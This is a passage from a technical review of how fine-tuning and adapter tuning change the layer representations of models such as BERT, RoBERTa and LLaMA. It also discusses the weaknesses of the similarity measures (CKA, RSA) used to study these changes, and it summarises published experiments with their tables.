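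Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, found a CKA of 0.99 between the middle layers of two Qwen3 models, although one scored 24.5 per cent on a set of mathematics problems and the other 82.9 per cent. They traced the high similarity to a few extreme coordinates. In the larger model, the largest coordinate was typically 57 times the size of the median. They also projected the two models' vectors to a common size and measured the cosine between them, which fell from 0.88 to 0.29 when they removed the top 1 per cent of coordinates. Two other models, which were of the same lineage, shared 93 per cent of their extreme coordinates. A tuned model probably also inherits most of its extreme coordinates from its base model, and these can hide drift in the rest of the layer.

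Cosine similarity has the same problem. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine between randomly chosen tokens in four language models. In BERT's eleventh layer, one of the 768 coordinates contributed 88 per cent of the average cosine. RSA ignores the average level of the cosines, so a large but constant coordinate would do little harm. To see whether the coordinate also affected how the cosines varied, Timkey and van Schijndel removed it, recomputed the cosines, and checked how well the new values predicted the old ones. The new values explained 4.6 per cent of the variance in layer 11 and 21 per cent in layer 12, compared with 99.9 per cent in the embedding layer. An RSA score for such a late layer therefore depends largely on how tuning changed one coordinate.

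It is harder to say whether that coordinate affects the model's predictions. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely changed the word predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, but in BERT there was less of a mismatch between a coordinate's influence on similarity and its influence on predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in nearly all layers, but not in the early layers of BERT. However, standardisation makes CKA depend on the choice of axes, so the score is no longer invariant to rotation.

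The extreme coordinates could raise or lower a similarity score. Timkey and van Schijndel cite work that attributes them largely to the scale parameters of layer normalisation. Adapter tuning and full fine-tuning both usually train these parameters, so either could lower RSA considerably by changing only a few of them.

CKA also falls very little when the vectors change only slightly. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives a bound in which the drop in CKA grows with the square of the change to the vectors. In the earlier example with four vectors, stretching the first coordinate by 10 per cent lowers CKA by 0.0045, and stretching it by 20 per cent lowers it by 0.016, about three and a half times as much. If adapters move the vectors in the same directions as full fine-tuning but half as far, they may therefore lower CKA by only about a quarter as much.

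### Changing CKA without changing what the network does

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that CKA can collapse when part of a dataset moves. They took a set of vectors, left a fraction ρ of them (at most half) in place, and shifted the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the shifted set approaches

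(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖² / s) × √γ,

where m is the mean of the vectors that stayed, s is the average squared length of all the vectors, and γ is again the participation ratio. The result also covers a single outlier. If one typical vector out of 10,000 moves far enough and γ is 100, CKA falls to about 0.001, although the other 9,999 vectors are exactly where they were.

An experiment on a small network trained to sort images into ten classes confirmed this. The researchers moved a group of images' vectors in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to nearly 0, while one linear classifier still sorted both the original and the moved vectors with over 90 per cent accuracy. Moving a single point also lowered CKA, but the point had to move much farther.

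Davari and colleagues then retrained the network to produce whatever CKA heat map they chose while keeping its outputs the same. They made all the layers look alike, made them look different, and drew a Christmas tree and a carrot. Accuracy fell from 85.9 per cent to between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. In the network whose layers all looked alike, training had pushed some images of a single class away from the rest, much as the theorem would suggest.

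Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not arise in many applications, but training on a classification task does tend to move whole groups of inputs apart. If full fine-tuning separates the classes further than adapters do, its CKA will be lower even if both methods preserve the relations within each class equally well.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero. Duplicating hidden units is enough to cause this, because the copies add variance to only some directions.

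High scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared the image network with an untrained network and with one trained on random labels. The early layers had high CKA in both comparisons, yet the filters in the first two layers were very different. High early-layer similarity in a drift curve may arise partly because both models received the same inputs.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures detect changes that affect how useful representations are. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a probe (a small classifier) on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They had to delete 97 per cent of the components before CKA showed a larger difference from the original layer than it showed between BERT models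 pretrained from different random seeds. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

They also tried the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. It passed the yardstick after about 85 per cent of the components were removed, when the probe was at 70 per cent. A weighted version of CCA passed it after about 55 per cent were removed, when the probe was at 75 per cent.

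They then asked whether larger distances between representations went with larger differences in performance. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| What differed between the BERT representations | Performance measured | CKA | Procrustes | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, matching questions to answers | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
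| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs that defeat word-overlap shortcuts | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

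CKA did best where the representations came from different layers. It did worst of the three measures in the fourth row, which is closer to a drift study because it compares fine-tuned copies of one base model. None of the measures worked well in the last two rows. Small differences in CKA between two tuned models are therefore weak evidence about how differently the models will behave.

### Choices that move a drift curve

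Similarity scores depend on which tokens' vectors are compared. Training acts most directly on the classification token, the only one that BERT's output layer uses, so comparing classification tokens will probably show more drift near the top than comparing all tokens, under both tuning methods. Using only classification tokens also gives one vector per text, which makes small samples and inflated CKA more likely. Cosine RSA can also be misleading for tokens at the start of the input. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT), the average cosine between pairs of first-position tokens was above 0.99. RSA then correlates very small differences between nearly identical vectors, and even slight tuning may change the pattern of those differences.

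Averaging the tokens of each text can hide drift. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that after a certain layer in large language models, the first token's vector becomes very long and points in almost the same direction for every input. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that including this token in the averages brought the cosine close to 1.000 for essentially any two words, so it had to be left out. Centring doesn't fully remove the token's effect, because it removes only what is constant across texts, and the first token makes up a larger share of the average in a short text than in a long one. CKA could then partly measure text length, which is the same for both models. This would raise the scores of both adapters and full fine-tuning and shrink the gap between them.

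The choice of tokens can greatly affect the score. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of a language model with an image model, debiased CKA was 0.41 for the average over the tokens that the language model generated, 0.29 for the best single generated token, and 0.18 for the average over the caption's own tokens.

**Where activations are recorded.** *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) lists 11 points within a single layer at which to record activations. With bottleneck adapters, recording before a layer's adapter captures the effects of earlier adapters but not of that one, so it understates how much adapter tuning changes the model. At the first layer's attention output, which no adapter precedes, the adapter-tuned model matches the base model exactly, while a fully fine-tuned model differs because its attention weights have changed. Recording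 after the skip connection and layer normalisation is fairer because it includes everything the layer has done under either method. It may show less drift for both methods than recording just before the skip connection, because the skip connection adds back the layer's incoming vector.

Some studies pass each hidden representation through the model's output layer and measure how well it predicts the answer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach alongside CKA and notes that it measures how well the task's output can be recovered from a layer, not how much the layer's geometry has changed. A tuning method could therefore score well on one measure and badly on the other.

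With too few inputs, ordinary CKA is too high for both adapter tuning and full fine-tuning. This usually narrows the gap between them, unless one method leaves many more dimensions in use than the other. The number of inputs needed depends on the kernel. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models and found that linear CKA settled by 10,000 images, while a kernel that emphasised close neighbours needed 30,000. Drift scores from studies with different sample sizes are not comparable without debiasing, and even then the choice of texts can affect them.

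A comparison of one adapter run with one full fine-tuning run could favour either method by luck. Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT-base that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. All had learned the task about equally well, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on the sentence pairs designed to defeat word-overlap shortcuts. The correlations in the fourth row of the table show that these differences were partly visible in the representations. Resampling the inputs measures only the uncertainty from the choice of texts, so the researcher has to train each method several times and check whether the gap between the methods is larger than the spread within each.

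## Which layers does full fine-tuning change?

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but in most models studied, representations change most in the last few layers and barely change in the early ones. Merchant and colleagues found this pattern in BERT in 2020, and later studies found it in much larger language models. How far the changes extend toward the early layers depends on the task and the architecture, and some vision models don't follow this pattern.

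### Three tasks in BERT

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. MNLI has about 433,000 sentence pairs, and the model's output layer for this task uses only the classification token. SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and the model marks where each answer starts and ends. In dependency parsing, the model links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. They included parsing as a contrast because earlier work suggested that BERT already contains much of the information needed for it.

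They scored each tuned model against its base model with the RSA procedure described earlier. Later papers sometimes misreport the measure. For example, *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) says the study used CKA.

On Wikipedia sentences, all three models stayed very close to the base model in the layers nearest the input. The MNLI model drifted least, with an RSA score still at 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model resembled the base model through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

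To find out which of these changes the tasks required, Merchant and colleagues also froze the embeddings and a growing number of lower layers, training only the layers above. MNLI accuracy held up until they froze the last two layers as well. SQuAD performance dropped significantly when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing performance fell even faster. The tasks ranked in the same order as in the RSA curves.

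Freezing is an imperfect test because BERT's frozen upper layers may already compute features that help with the task. The researchers therefore also removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest. They report in the text that three layers were enough to come close to the full model on MNLI and five on SQuAD, but the caption to their plot puts both at about layer 6. Parsing needed more layers. They suggest that most MNLI examples need only shallow processing, while a parser may need several layers to build up a sentence's tree structure.

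The output layer for MNLI uses the vector of only one token per input, while those for SQuAD and parsing use the vectors of all the words. The RSA scores come from randomly chosen tokens, most of which the MNLI output layer never uses. The choice of tokens, rather than the depth of processing, may therefore explain some of the gap between MNLI and the other two tasks.

### What the probes found

To test whether linguistic information survived fine-tuning, Merchant and colleagues trained a probe on each model's hidden representations to label features such as parts of speech. The table shows the probe's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, out of 100) on the base model, and how much that score changed on other models. The last column is for a BERT with random weights.

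| Feature | Base model | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −13.61 |
| Phrase type | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −12.88 |
| Grammatical dependency | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 | −18.19 |
| Type of named entity | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 | −9.97 |
| Semantic role | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −15.04 |
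| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −6.15 |
| Semantic proto-role | 84.61 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 | −12.21 |
| Relation between entities | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −40.53 |

Of the 21 drops after fine-tuning, 17 are smaller than 2 points. Merchant and colleagues call the drops comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, about 0.7 points either way. This slightly understates them, since seven of the 24 changes are drops of more than 1 point. The largest drop, 2.9 points for semantic roles after SQuAD, is still small compared with the 15 points lost with random weights. Training on parsing improved the detection of phrase types by more than 4 points.

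A second kind of probe tested whether whole parse trees could be recovered from the vectors. It fits a linear transformation that makes the squared distance between two words' vectors match the number of steps between the words in the tree. This probe performed better on the parsing model from about layer 5 onward, close to where RSA first showed drift. It performed slightly worse on the MNLI and SQuAD models, mainly in the final layer.

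The layers with low RSA scores had therefore kept most of the grammatical information that the probes tested for. The two results are compatible because each probe is trained from scratch on the tuned vectors, so it can still detect information that has moved to a different direction.

### Task text and other text

The RSA scores above come from Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pretraining data. When Merchant and colleagues used unseen examples from MNLI or SQuAD instead, the tuned models drifted considerably more from the base model, again mainly in the top layers. Training examples didn't give significantly different results from unseen ones, so the extra drift wasn't due to memorised text. The input format didn't cause it either, since single sentences from MNLI and single questions from SQuAD gave similar trends.

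The score of 0.84 for MNLI thus understates how much the model changed on the kind of text it was fine-tuned on. A comparison of two tuning methods could also give different results on task text and on general text. Merchant and colleagues see the larger change on task text as a possible weakness of fine-tuning, because new behaviour that appears mainly on such text may not generalise.

### Late layers that can be removed

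Phang and colleagues extended the comparison to twelve tasks and three models (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA). They fine-tuned each model on each task for up to 10,000 steps and computed CKA between the classification-token vectors of different layers. The two blocks already described for ALBERT appeared in almost every tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT model, and only the earlier block resembled the base model. The boundary between the blocks was often sharper in RoBERTa, perhaps because ALBERT's shared weights make it difficult for representations to change abruptly from one layer to the next.

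A small sample can inflate CKA, and some of these tasks have only a few hundred validation examples. This could have exaggerated the similarity within each block, but it cannot explain the low similarity between blocks.

If the last few layers all output similar vectors, most of them may contribute little to the model's output. Phang and colleagues tested this by passing an intermediate layer's vector straight to the trained output layer, with no further training. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify Yelp reviews scored 95.5 per cent without its top four layers and 96.1 per cent with them. Performance was very poor when they instead trained a new output layer on intermediate vectors from the base model. Fine-tuning had therefore made essential changes to layers below the ones they could discard. Skipping the first layer greatly reduced performance on several tasks.

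The top layers of fine-tuned RoBERTa differ greatly from the base model's, yet several of them can be removed. Much of their drift probably comes from a change lower down, near the boundary between the blocks, that the skip connections carry upward.

ELECTRA's late layers, by contrast, were mostly unlike one another, with only faint blocks of similar layers on a few tasks. Its performance collapsed when Phang and colleagues removed almost any number of these layers. They suspect that the pretraining task explains the difference. ELECTRA learns to classify each token as original or replaced, while RoBERTa and ALBERT learn to predict missing words from a large vocabulary.

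### Larger language models

Recent studies of larger models mostly agree with the early work on BERT. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports CKA for four fully fine-tuned models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights, each trained on six datasets for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Because the models have different numbers of layers, the CKA curves use relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total. For every model and dataset, the largest changes came in roughly the last tenth of the layers. (Whether the layers that change most are also the ones that matter most for the task is a separate question, and the study found only a weak link.)

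In OLMo2-32B, the change was small and concentrated in the late layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that CKA stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports the largest divergence at the third-to-last layer of its model. That study used only 150 prompts, few enough to inflate CKA, but the curve had nearly the same shape with paraphrased prompts and across three training runs.

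High scores at this scale do not necessarily mean that little has changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) trained the small language model Gemma 3 1B on MultiNLI (MNLI). The cosine similarity between the model's vectors before and after training was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22. The paper calls it naive to conclude that fine-tuning barely disturbs the model, because a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses each vector as a combination of a few learned features, revealed more drift than the raw cosines did.

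*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) is the broadest survey, with 240 training runs on 15 models, two of which are not transformers. At seven depths in each model, Billa averaged the token vectors of 290 short inputs and compared the averages before and after training, using CKA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance. The slope of a line fitted through the seven values is positive if the change grows towards the output, and it was positive in 189 of the 190 runs in the main comparison.

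That count includes runs in which Billa froze the lower half of the layers, which made it almost certain that change would be concentrated in the later layers. It also includes runs in which each layer had a learning rate 5 per cent lower than the layer above it, which also favours later change. The cleanest evidence comes from the 38 runs in which every weight could change at the same learning rate, and the slope was positive in all of them.

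The last layer's share of the change depends strongly on the architecture. Measured by CKA, the last layer accounted for 41 per cent of the total change across the seven depths in BERT-base, 47 per cent in Pythia, 98 per cent in GPT-2 and 100 per cent in OPT. The GPT-2 and OPT figures may be partly an artefact of averaging over all tokens, because the first token's vector has a very large norm, which can hide changes in the other tokens.

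### Why do the late layers change most?

Lower layers may change less because they receive smaller updates. Training passes the error signal backwards from the output, and the signal often weakens before it reaches the lower layers. Merchant and colleagues suggested this as a first explanation, but could not tell whether it was the cause or whether the tasks needed little change in those layers.

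Billa tested it by giving every layer updates of the same relative size. After each training step, the program kept the direction of a layer's update but rescaled its length:

W_new = W_old + 0.001 × (‖W_old‖ / ‖ΔW‖) × ΔW.

Here W_old is all the layer's weights before the step, and ΔW is the update that ordinary training would have made. Each layer's weights therefore moved by 0.1 per cent of their own size at every step. If unequal updates were the only cause of the slope, it should have disappeared.

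It disappeared in some models but not in others. The table gives the Procrustes slopes for two kinds of training. The first continues the model's pretraining task, which is predicting missing words for BERT and the next word for the other models. The second is SimCSE, which trains a model to give similar vectors to two slightly different passes of the same sentence and dissimilar vectors to different sentences.

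| Model | Pretraining exercise, ordinary updates | Pretraining exercise, equal updates | SimCSE, ordinary updates | SimCSE, equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |

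In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, the feed-forward block works on the output of attention. In Pythia and CodeGen, attention and the feed-forward block take the same input, and the layer adds their outputs. Billa first linked the difference in results to this difference in design, because the slope persisted in 10 of 12 cases for the first group but only 2 of 8 for the second (3 counting a slope of 0.018). The link weakened in larger models. With equal updates, Pythia-1.4B had a slope of 0.265 and OPT-1.3B only 0.099.

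The negative slopes for SimCSE are hard to interpret. In the models that predict the next word, SimCSE produces almost no error signal in the early layers. Rescaling turns the tiny, noisy updates in these layers into full-sized ones, so the layers may change a great deal for no useful reason.

The positive slope under equal updates shows that unequal update sizes can't fully account for late change in BERT or GPT-2, but it doesn't show that their late layers have a special role in learning the task. Changes carry forward from layer to layer, so drift could build up towards the output even if every layer contributed equally.

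A model that has to produce a new kind of answer might mainly need to change the layers just below its output. Merchant and colleagues found the final layer particularly sensitive to whether the task used the classification token or spans of text. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) more directly compares two versions of a robot-control model, one that outputs movements as discrete tokens and one that outputs them as continuous numbers. On the same tasks, their representations differed mainly in the final third of the layers. Four continuous-output models trained on different sets of tasks were much more alike, with CKA between 0.973 and 0.992 at layer 31. Changing the output format thus altered the late layers more than changing the tasks did, although the two versions may also have differed in other ways.

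However, later layers can change more than earlier ones even without a new output format. Billa's runs used either the model's pretrained output layer or none, and change still increased with depth, even when a model only continued training on its pretraining task.

In Merchant and colleagues' experiments, how deeply fine-tuning changed BERT depended on the task. Billa tried to predict such differences before any fine-tuning. For each fine-tuning task, Billa computed how the error would push the final layer's vectors and compared this with the push from the pretraining task. The slope tended to be steeper when the two differed more. This held in eight of nine models, which would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

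Next-sentence prediction in BERT had a steeper slope than this distance predicted, averaging 1.09 compared with 0.26 for predicting missing words. BERT's pretrained output layer for next-sentence prediction labelled 88 per cent of the inputs "is next", although only half the pairs were consecutive. Nearly every example therefore pushed the vectors in a similar direction, which concentrated the change near the output.

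Billa also trained only the top few layers, increasing the number until the final loss was within 5 per cent of the loss from training the whole model. BERT needed one layer for next-sentence prediction, six for predicting missing words, and all twelve for SimCSE. SimCSE's drift was concentrated near the output too, so a layer with little drift may still need to change.

### Models that change earlier

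Some vision transformers also change in their early layers. Vision transformers split an image into patches and process them much as BERT processes tokens. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared ViT-B/16 models pretrained on different data. They fine-tuned each model on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings of everyday objects, and measured CKA on three sets of images.

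The deeper layers changed more in all the models, but the models pretrained on the two largest collections, LAION-2B with about 2 billion images and OpenAI's private set of 400 million, also changed considerably in earlier layers. In the sixth of the twelve blocks, CKA dropped sharply at the second feed-forward matrix but not at the first. The drop was larger in models with more pretraining data, and especially clear on images from outside the fine-tuning set. BERT, by contrast, changed more on text from the task.

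These two models also lost the most accuracy on image collections they had not been tuned on. The LAION-2B model lost an average of 38.1 percentage points across the benchmark. To test whether the sixth block was responsible, Hwang and colleagues froze the affected matrix, and the loss grew to 50.1 points. They concluded that the drift in that block accompanies the accuracy loss but isn't a local cause that freezing can remove.

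The training settings mattered a lot. With a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points. Its early-layer drift may therefore be due partly to large training steps, not just to the pretraining data.

A vision-language model tuned to estimate floodwater depth is a clearer exception to the late-layer pattern, though it may not have been fully fine-tuned. *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026) reports the largest drift in layers 13 to 22, with CKA as low as 0.395 at layer 17. In layers 23 to 38, where probes could decode the water depth, CKA was between 0.68 and 0.78. The paper attributes this to the middle layers reorganising visual information and the later layers converting it into a number. If so, a task that needs new visual features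 may change earlier layers than a task that only needs a new answer format.

### Choosing layers to tune

Training fewer layers saves memory and time, and a drift curve might seem to recommend the last ones. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, choose layers by a different kind of similarity. Before any training, they run examples of the task through the base model and compute, for layer i,

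importance = 1 − CKA(output of layer i − 1, output of layer i).

Because layer i takes the output of layer i − 1 as its input, comparing the two layers' outputs in the base model measures how much layer i transforms its input. This comparison doesn't measure drift, because it doesn't include a tuned model. Training can leave a layer unchanged even if it transforms its input heavily, and can greatly change a layer that does little in the base model.

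Ogawa and colleagues then trained LoRA only in the half of the layers with the highest importance. On GLUE, this cost 0.27 points on average with DeBERTa and 2.5 points with RoBERTa, compared with LoRA in every layer. For RoBERTa, it beat training the last six layers by 1.3 points, but the middle six by only 0.2. With larger models the results were mixed, as their scores on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval) show:

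| Model and test | LoRA in all layers | Half the layers, chosen by CKA | Middle half of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B, GSM8K | 42.85 | 47.28 | 45.33 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, HumanEval | 18.35 | 21.77 | 23.80 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 69.50 | 72.76 | 71.95 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 43.78 | 48.20 | 40.63 |
| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 75.11 | 74.58 | 76.72 |
| Gemma-7B, HumanEval | 53.70 | 51.56 | 50.20 |

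The first column comes from an earlier paper's experiments, so small differences from it mean little. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, and choosing by CKA did better in four of the six cases. Its main advantage was avoiding the large drop that the middle layers gave with Mistral on HumanEval.

In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) used a similar score, the average CKA between a layer and its neighbours on both sides. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the representation shifted most between layers 8 and 14 and very little after layer 15 on all five datasets they used. They then fine-tuned the model and restored small groups of layers to their original weights. The error rose most when they restored layers with low CKA. The rank correlation between CKA and the error ranged from −0.84 to −0.88 for this model and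 from −0.51 to −0.97 for four other chat models.

For LLaMA-2-7B without chat training, the correlation was close to zero, between −0.31 and 0.15, so the score may help only with models that have already had some fine-tuning. In the first 50 steps of training LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, training only the five layers with the lowest CKA reduced the error almost as fast as training every layer, and faster than training the five with the highest CKA.

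Billa placed LoRA in the layers whose representations had changed most in earlier runs. In Mamba, which is not a transformer, this beat a random choice of the same number of layers in five of six comparisons. In BERT, it did better than random layers with SimCSE but worse with next-sentence prediction and with predicting missing words. For missing words, the final loss was 2.44, compared with 2.31 for random layers. Spreading the same number of trainable weights over all the layers usually worked better than either way of choosing layers.

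## Do bottleneck adapters change the layers less?

Bottleneck adapters usually change BERT's hidden representations less than full fine-tuning does, although both methods change the last layers most. All three studies that compared them layer by layer found less change in the early and middle layers with adapters or similar lightweight methods, but their results for the last four layers conflict.

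### Token vectors in BERT-base

He et al. tuned BERT-base on four GLUE tasks, with bottleneck adapters and, separately, with full fine-tuning. The development examples in the table are labelled examples held back from training.

| Task | What the model judges | Training examples | Development examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable | 8,500 | 1,042 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 3,700 | 409 |
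| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 67,000 | 873 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,000 | 9,816 |

(The main plot has the label "STS-2", which is not a GLUE task. It is probably a slip for SST-2, though it could mean STS-B, a task of rating how similar two sentences are.)

For each task, they ran the base model and both tuned models on the development texts. They then picked the same 5,000 random tokens for all three models and computed cosine RSA between the base model and each tuned model at all 12 layers.

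The procedures of He et al. and Merchant et al. differ mainly in the text they used. Merchant et al. used mostly Wikipedia sentences and found more drift when they switched to text from the task. He et al. used only task text, so their curves probably show the models on the kind of text where they had changed most. He et al. also left out the classification token, the only token that BERT's output layer uses on these tasks. Their scores therefore cover the vectors for the surrounding words, but not the vector from which the model computes its answer.

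Adapter tuning and full fine-tuning both made most of their changes in the top layers. The adapter-tuned model stayed closer to the base model than the fully fine-tuned one at every layer, and the trend was similar on all four tasks. He et al. attribute the smaller change to the frozen weights and to the skip connection inside each adapter.

They repeated the comparison with XLM-R-large, a 24-layer model pretrained on text in 100 languages. They trained it in English to recognise names of people, places and organisations, then computed RSA on Chinese, Japanese and Thai text. This measures how much training in one language changes the model's representations of others. The curves appear in an appendix without comment and cover only layers 13 to 24, the upper half of the model.

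### Performance with few examples and in new languages

He and colleagues took the smaller drift as a sign of less forgetting and looked for settings in which it would improve performance. In one set of experiments, they cut the GLUE training sets to 1,000 or 5,000 examples. The table gives average scores over five runs:

| Model and training examples | Full fine-tuning | Adapters, width 64 | Adapters, best width for each task |
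|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 1,000 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, 1,000 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| BERT-base, 5,000 | 76.0 | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| RoBERTa-base, 5,000 | 80.4 | 80.7 | 80.8 |

With 1,000 examples, the adapters' average gain is 2.5 points for BERT and 0.7 for RoBERTa when each task uses the best of three adapter widths. With width 64 for every task, the gains shrink to 1.3 and 0.3 points. He and colleagues chose one learning rate and batch size for all of GLUE, so full fine-tuning had no setting that varied by task.

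MNLI and QQP account for about two-thirds of BERT's 2.5-point gain. MNLI counts twice in the average because it has two test sets. On QQP, a task of spotting duplicate questions, the score rose from 69.8 to 76.8 with the best width but only to 70.3 with width 64.

Width mattered even more on four small tasks with specialised text, such as classifying citations in computer science papers. RoBERTa-base averaged 78.5 with full fine-tuning and 80.4 with adapters of width 256, but only 77.2 with adapters of width 64. On tasks with at least 20,000 examples, adapters and full fine-tuning performed about equally well.

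The cross-lingual results are more consistent. He and colleagues trained XLM-R-large on English examples only and tested it on other languages:

| Task and test languages | Full fine-tuning | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging, English | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, other languages | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, non-Indo-European languages | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Name recognition, English | 84.6 | 83.9 |
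| Name recognition, other languages | 63.3 | 66.0 |
| Name recognition, non-Indo-European languages | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| Sentence inference, English | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| Sentence inference, other languages | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Sentence inference, non-Indo-European languages | 77.0 | 77.6 |

On tagging and named entity recognition, adapters did slightly worse in English but better in other languages. This is consistent with full fine-tuning fitting English more closely at the expense of other languages. These tasks have between 20,000 and 400,000 training examples, so scarce data can't explain the gains.

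Results for single languages are much noisier than the averages. In Hindi tagging, full fine-tuning scored 56.8 in an earlier published benchmark and 75.5 when He and colleagues reran it. Adapters scored 69.6, which is about 13 points better than the first score and 6 points worse than the second. In name recognition, adapters gained 18 points in Urdu and lost 7 in Malay.

Adapter tuning was also stable over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning. He et al. trained both methods on small samples of CoLA and MNLI at five rates from 0.00002 to 0.0001, with 20 runs at each. The results of full fine-tuning varied more at higher rates, and with RoBERTa it often collapsed above 0.00004.

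Finally, they compared adapters with Mixout, the technique that keeps returning randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values. All the models in the table are BERT-base with 1,000 training examples:

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning with Mixout | Adapters | Adapters with Mixout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 41.39 | 42.35 | 42.93 | 42.52 |
| MRPC | 83.56 | 84.00 | 84.79 | 83.80 |
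| QNLI | 80.51 | 80.03 | 80.54 | 80.67 |
| SST-2 | 87.84 | 87.71 | 88.02 | 87.66 |

If adapters did better because they keep a model near its pretrained state, Mixout should have given full fine-tuning much of the same benefit. It closed part of the gap with adapters on CoLA and MRPC but lowered the scores on QNLI and SST-2. Most of these differences are too small to interpret. On CoLA, the standard deviation across the five full fine-tuning runs was 4.0 points, more than twice the largest difference between methods. He and colleagues also report no RSA scores for the Mixout models, so it is unclear whether Mixout reduced drift.

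### What the design leaves open

For the GLUE models, He and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for adapters and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. The adapter-tuned models drifted less even though their rate was five times as high. This makes the result look stronger than it is, because the same rate has a different effect on different weights.

The Adam optimiser, which they used, moves each weight by very roughly the learning rate at each step. A step that moves N weights by that amount has a total length of √N times the rate:

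- Full fine-tuning: √110,000,000 × 0.00002 ≈ 0.21
- Adapters of width 64: √2,400,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.15
- Adapters of width 256: √9,500,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.31

By this estimate the two methods took steps of similar length, but such steps can affect the representations differently depending on which weights they move. Full fine-tuning might also have reached nearly the same accuracy with less drift at a lower learning rate. The learning rate may matter most near the output, because *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning of an image-and-text model at high rates changed attention mainly in the later layers.

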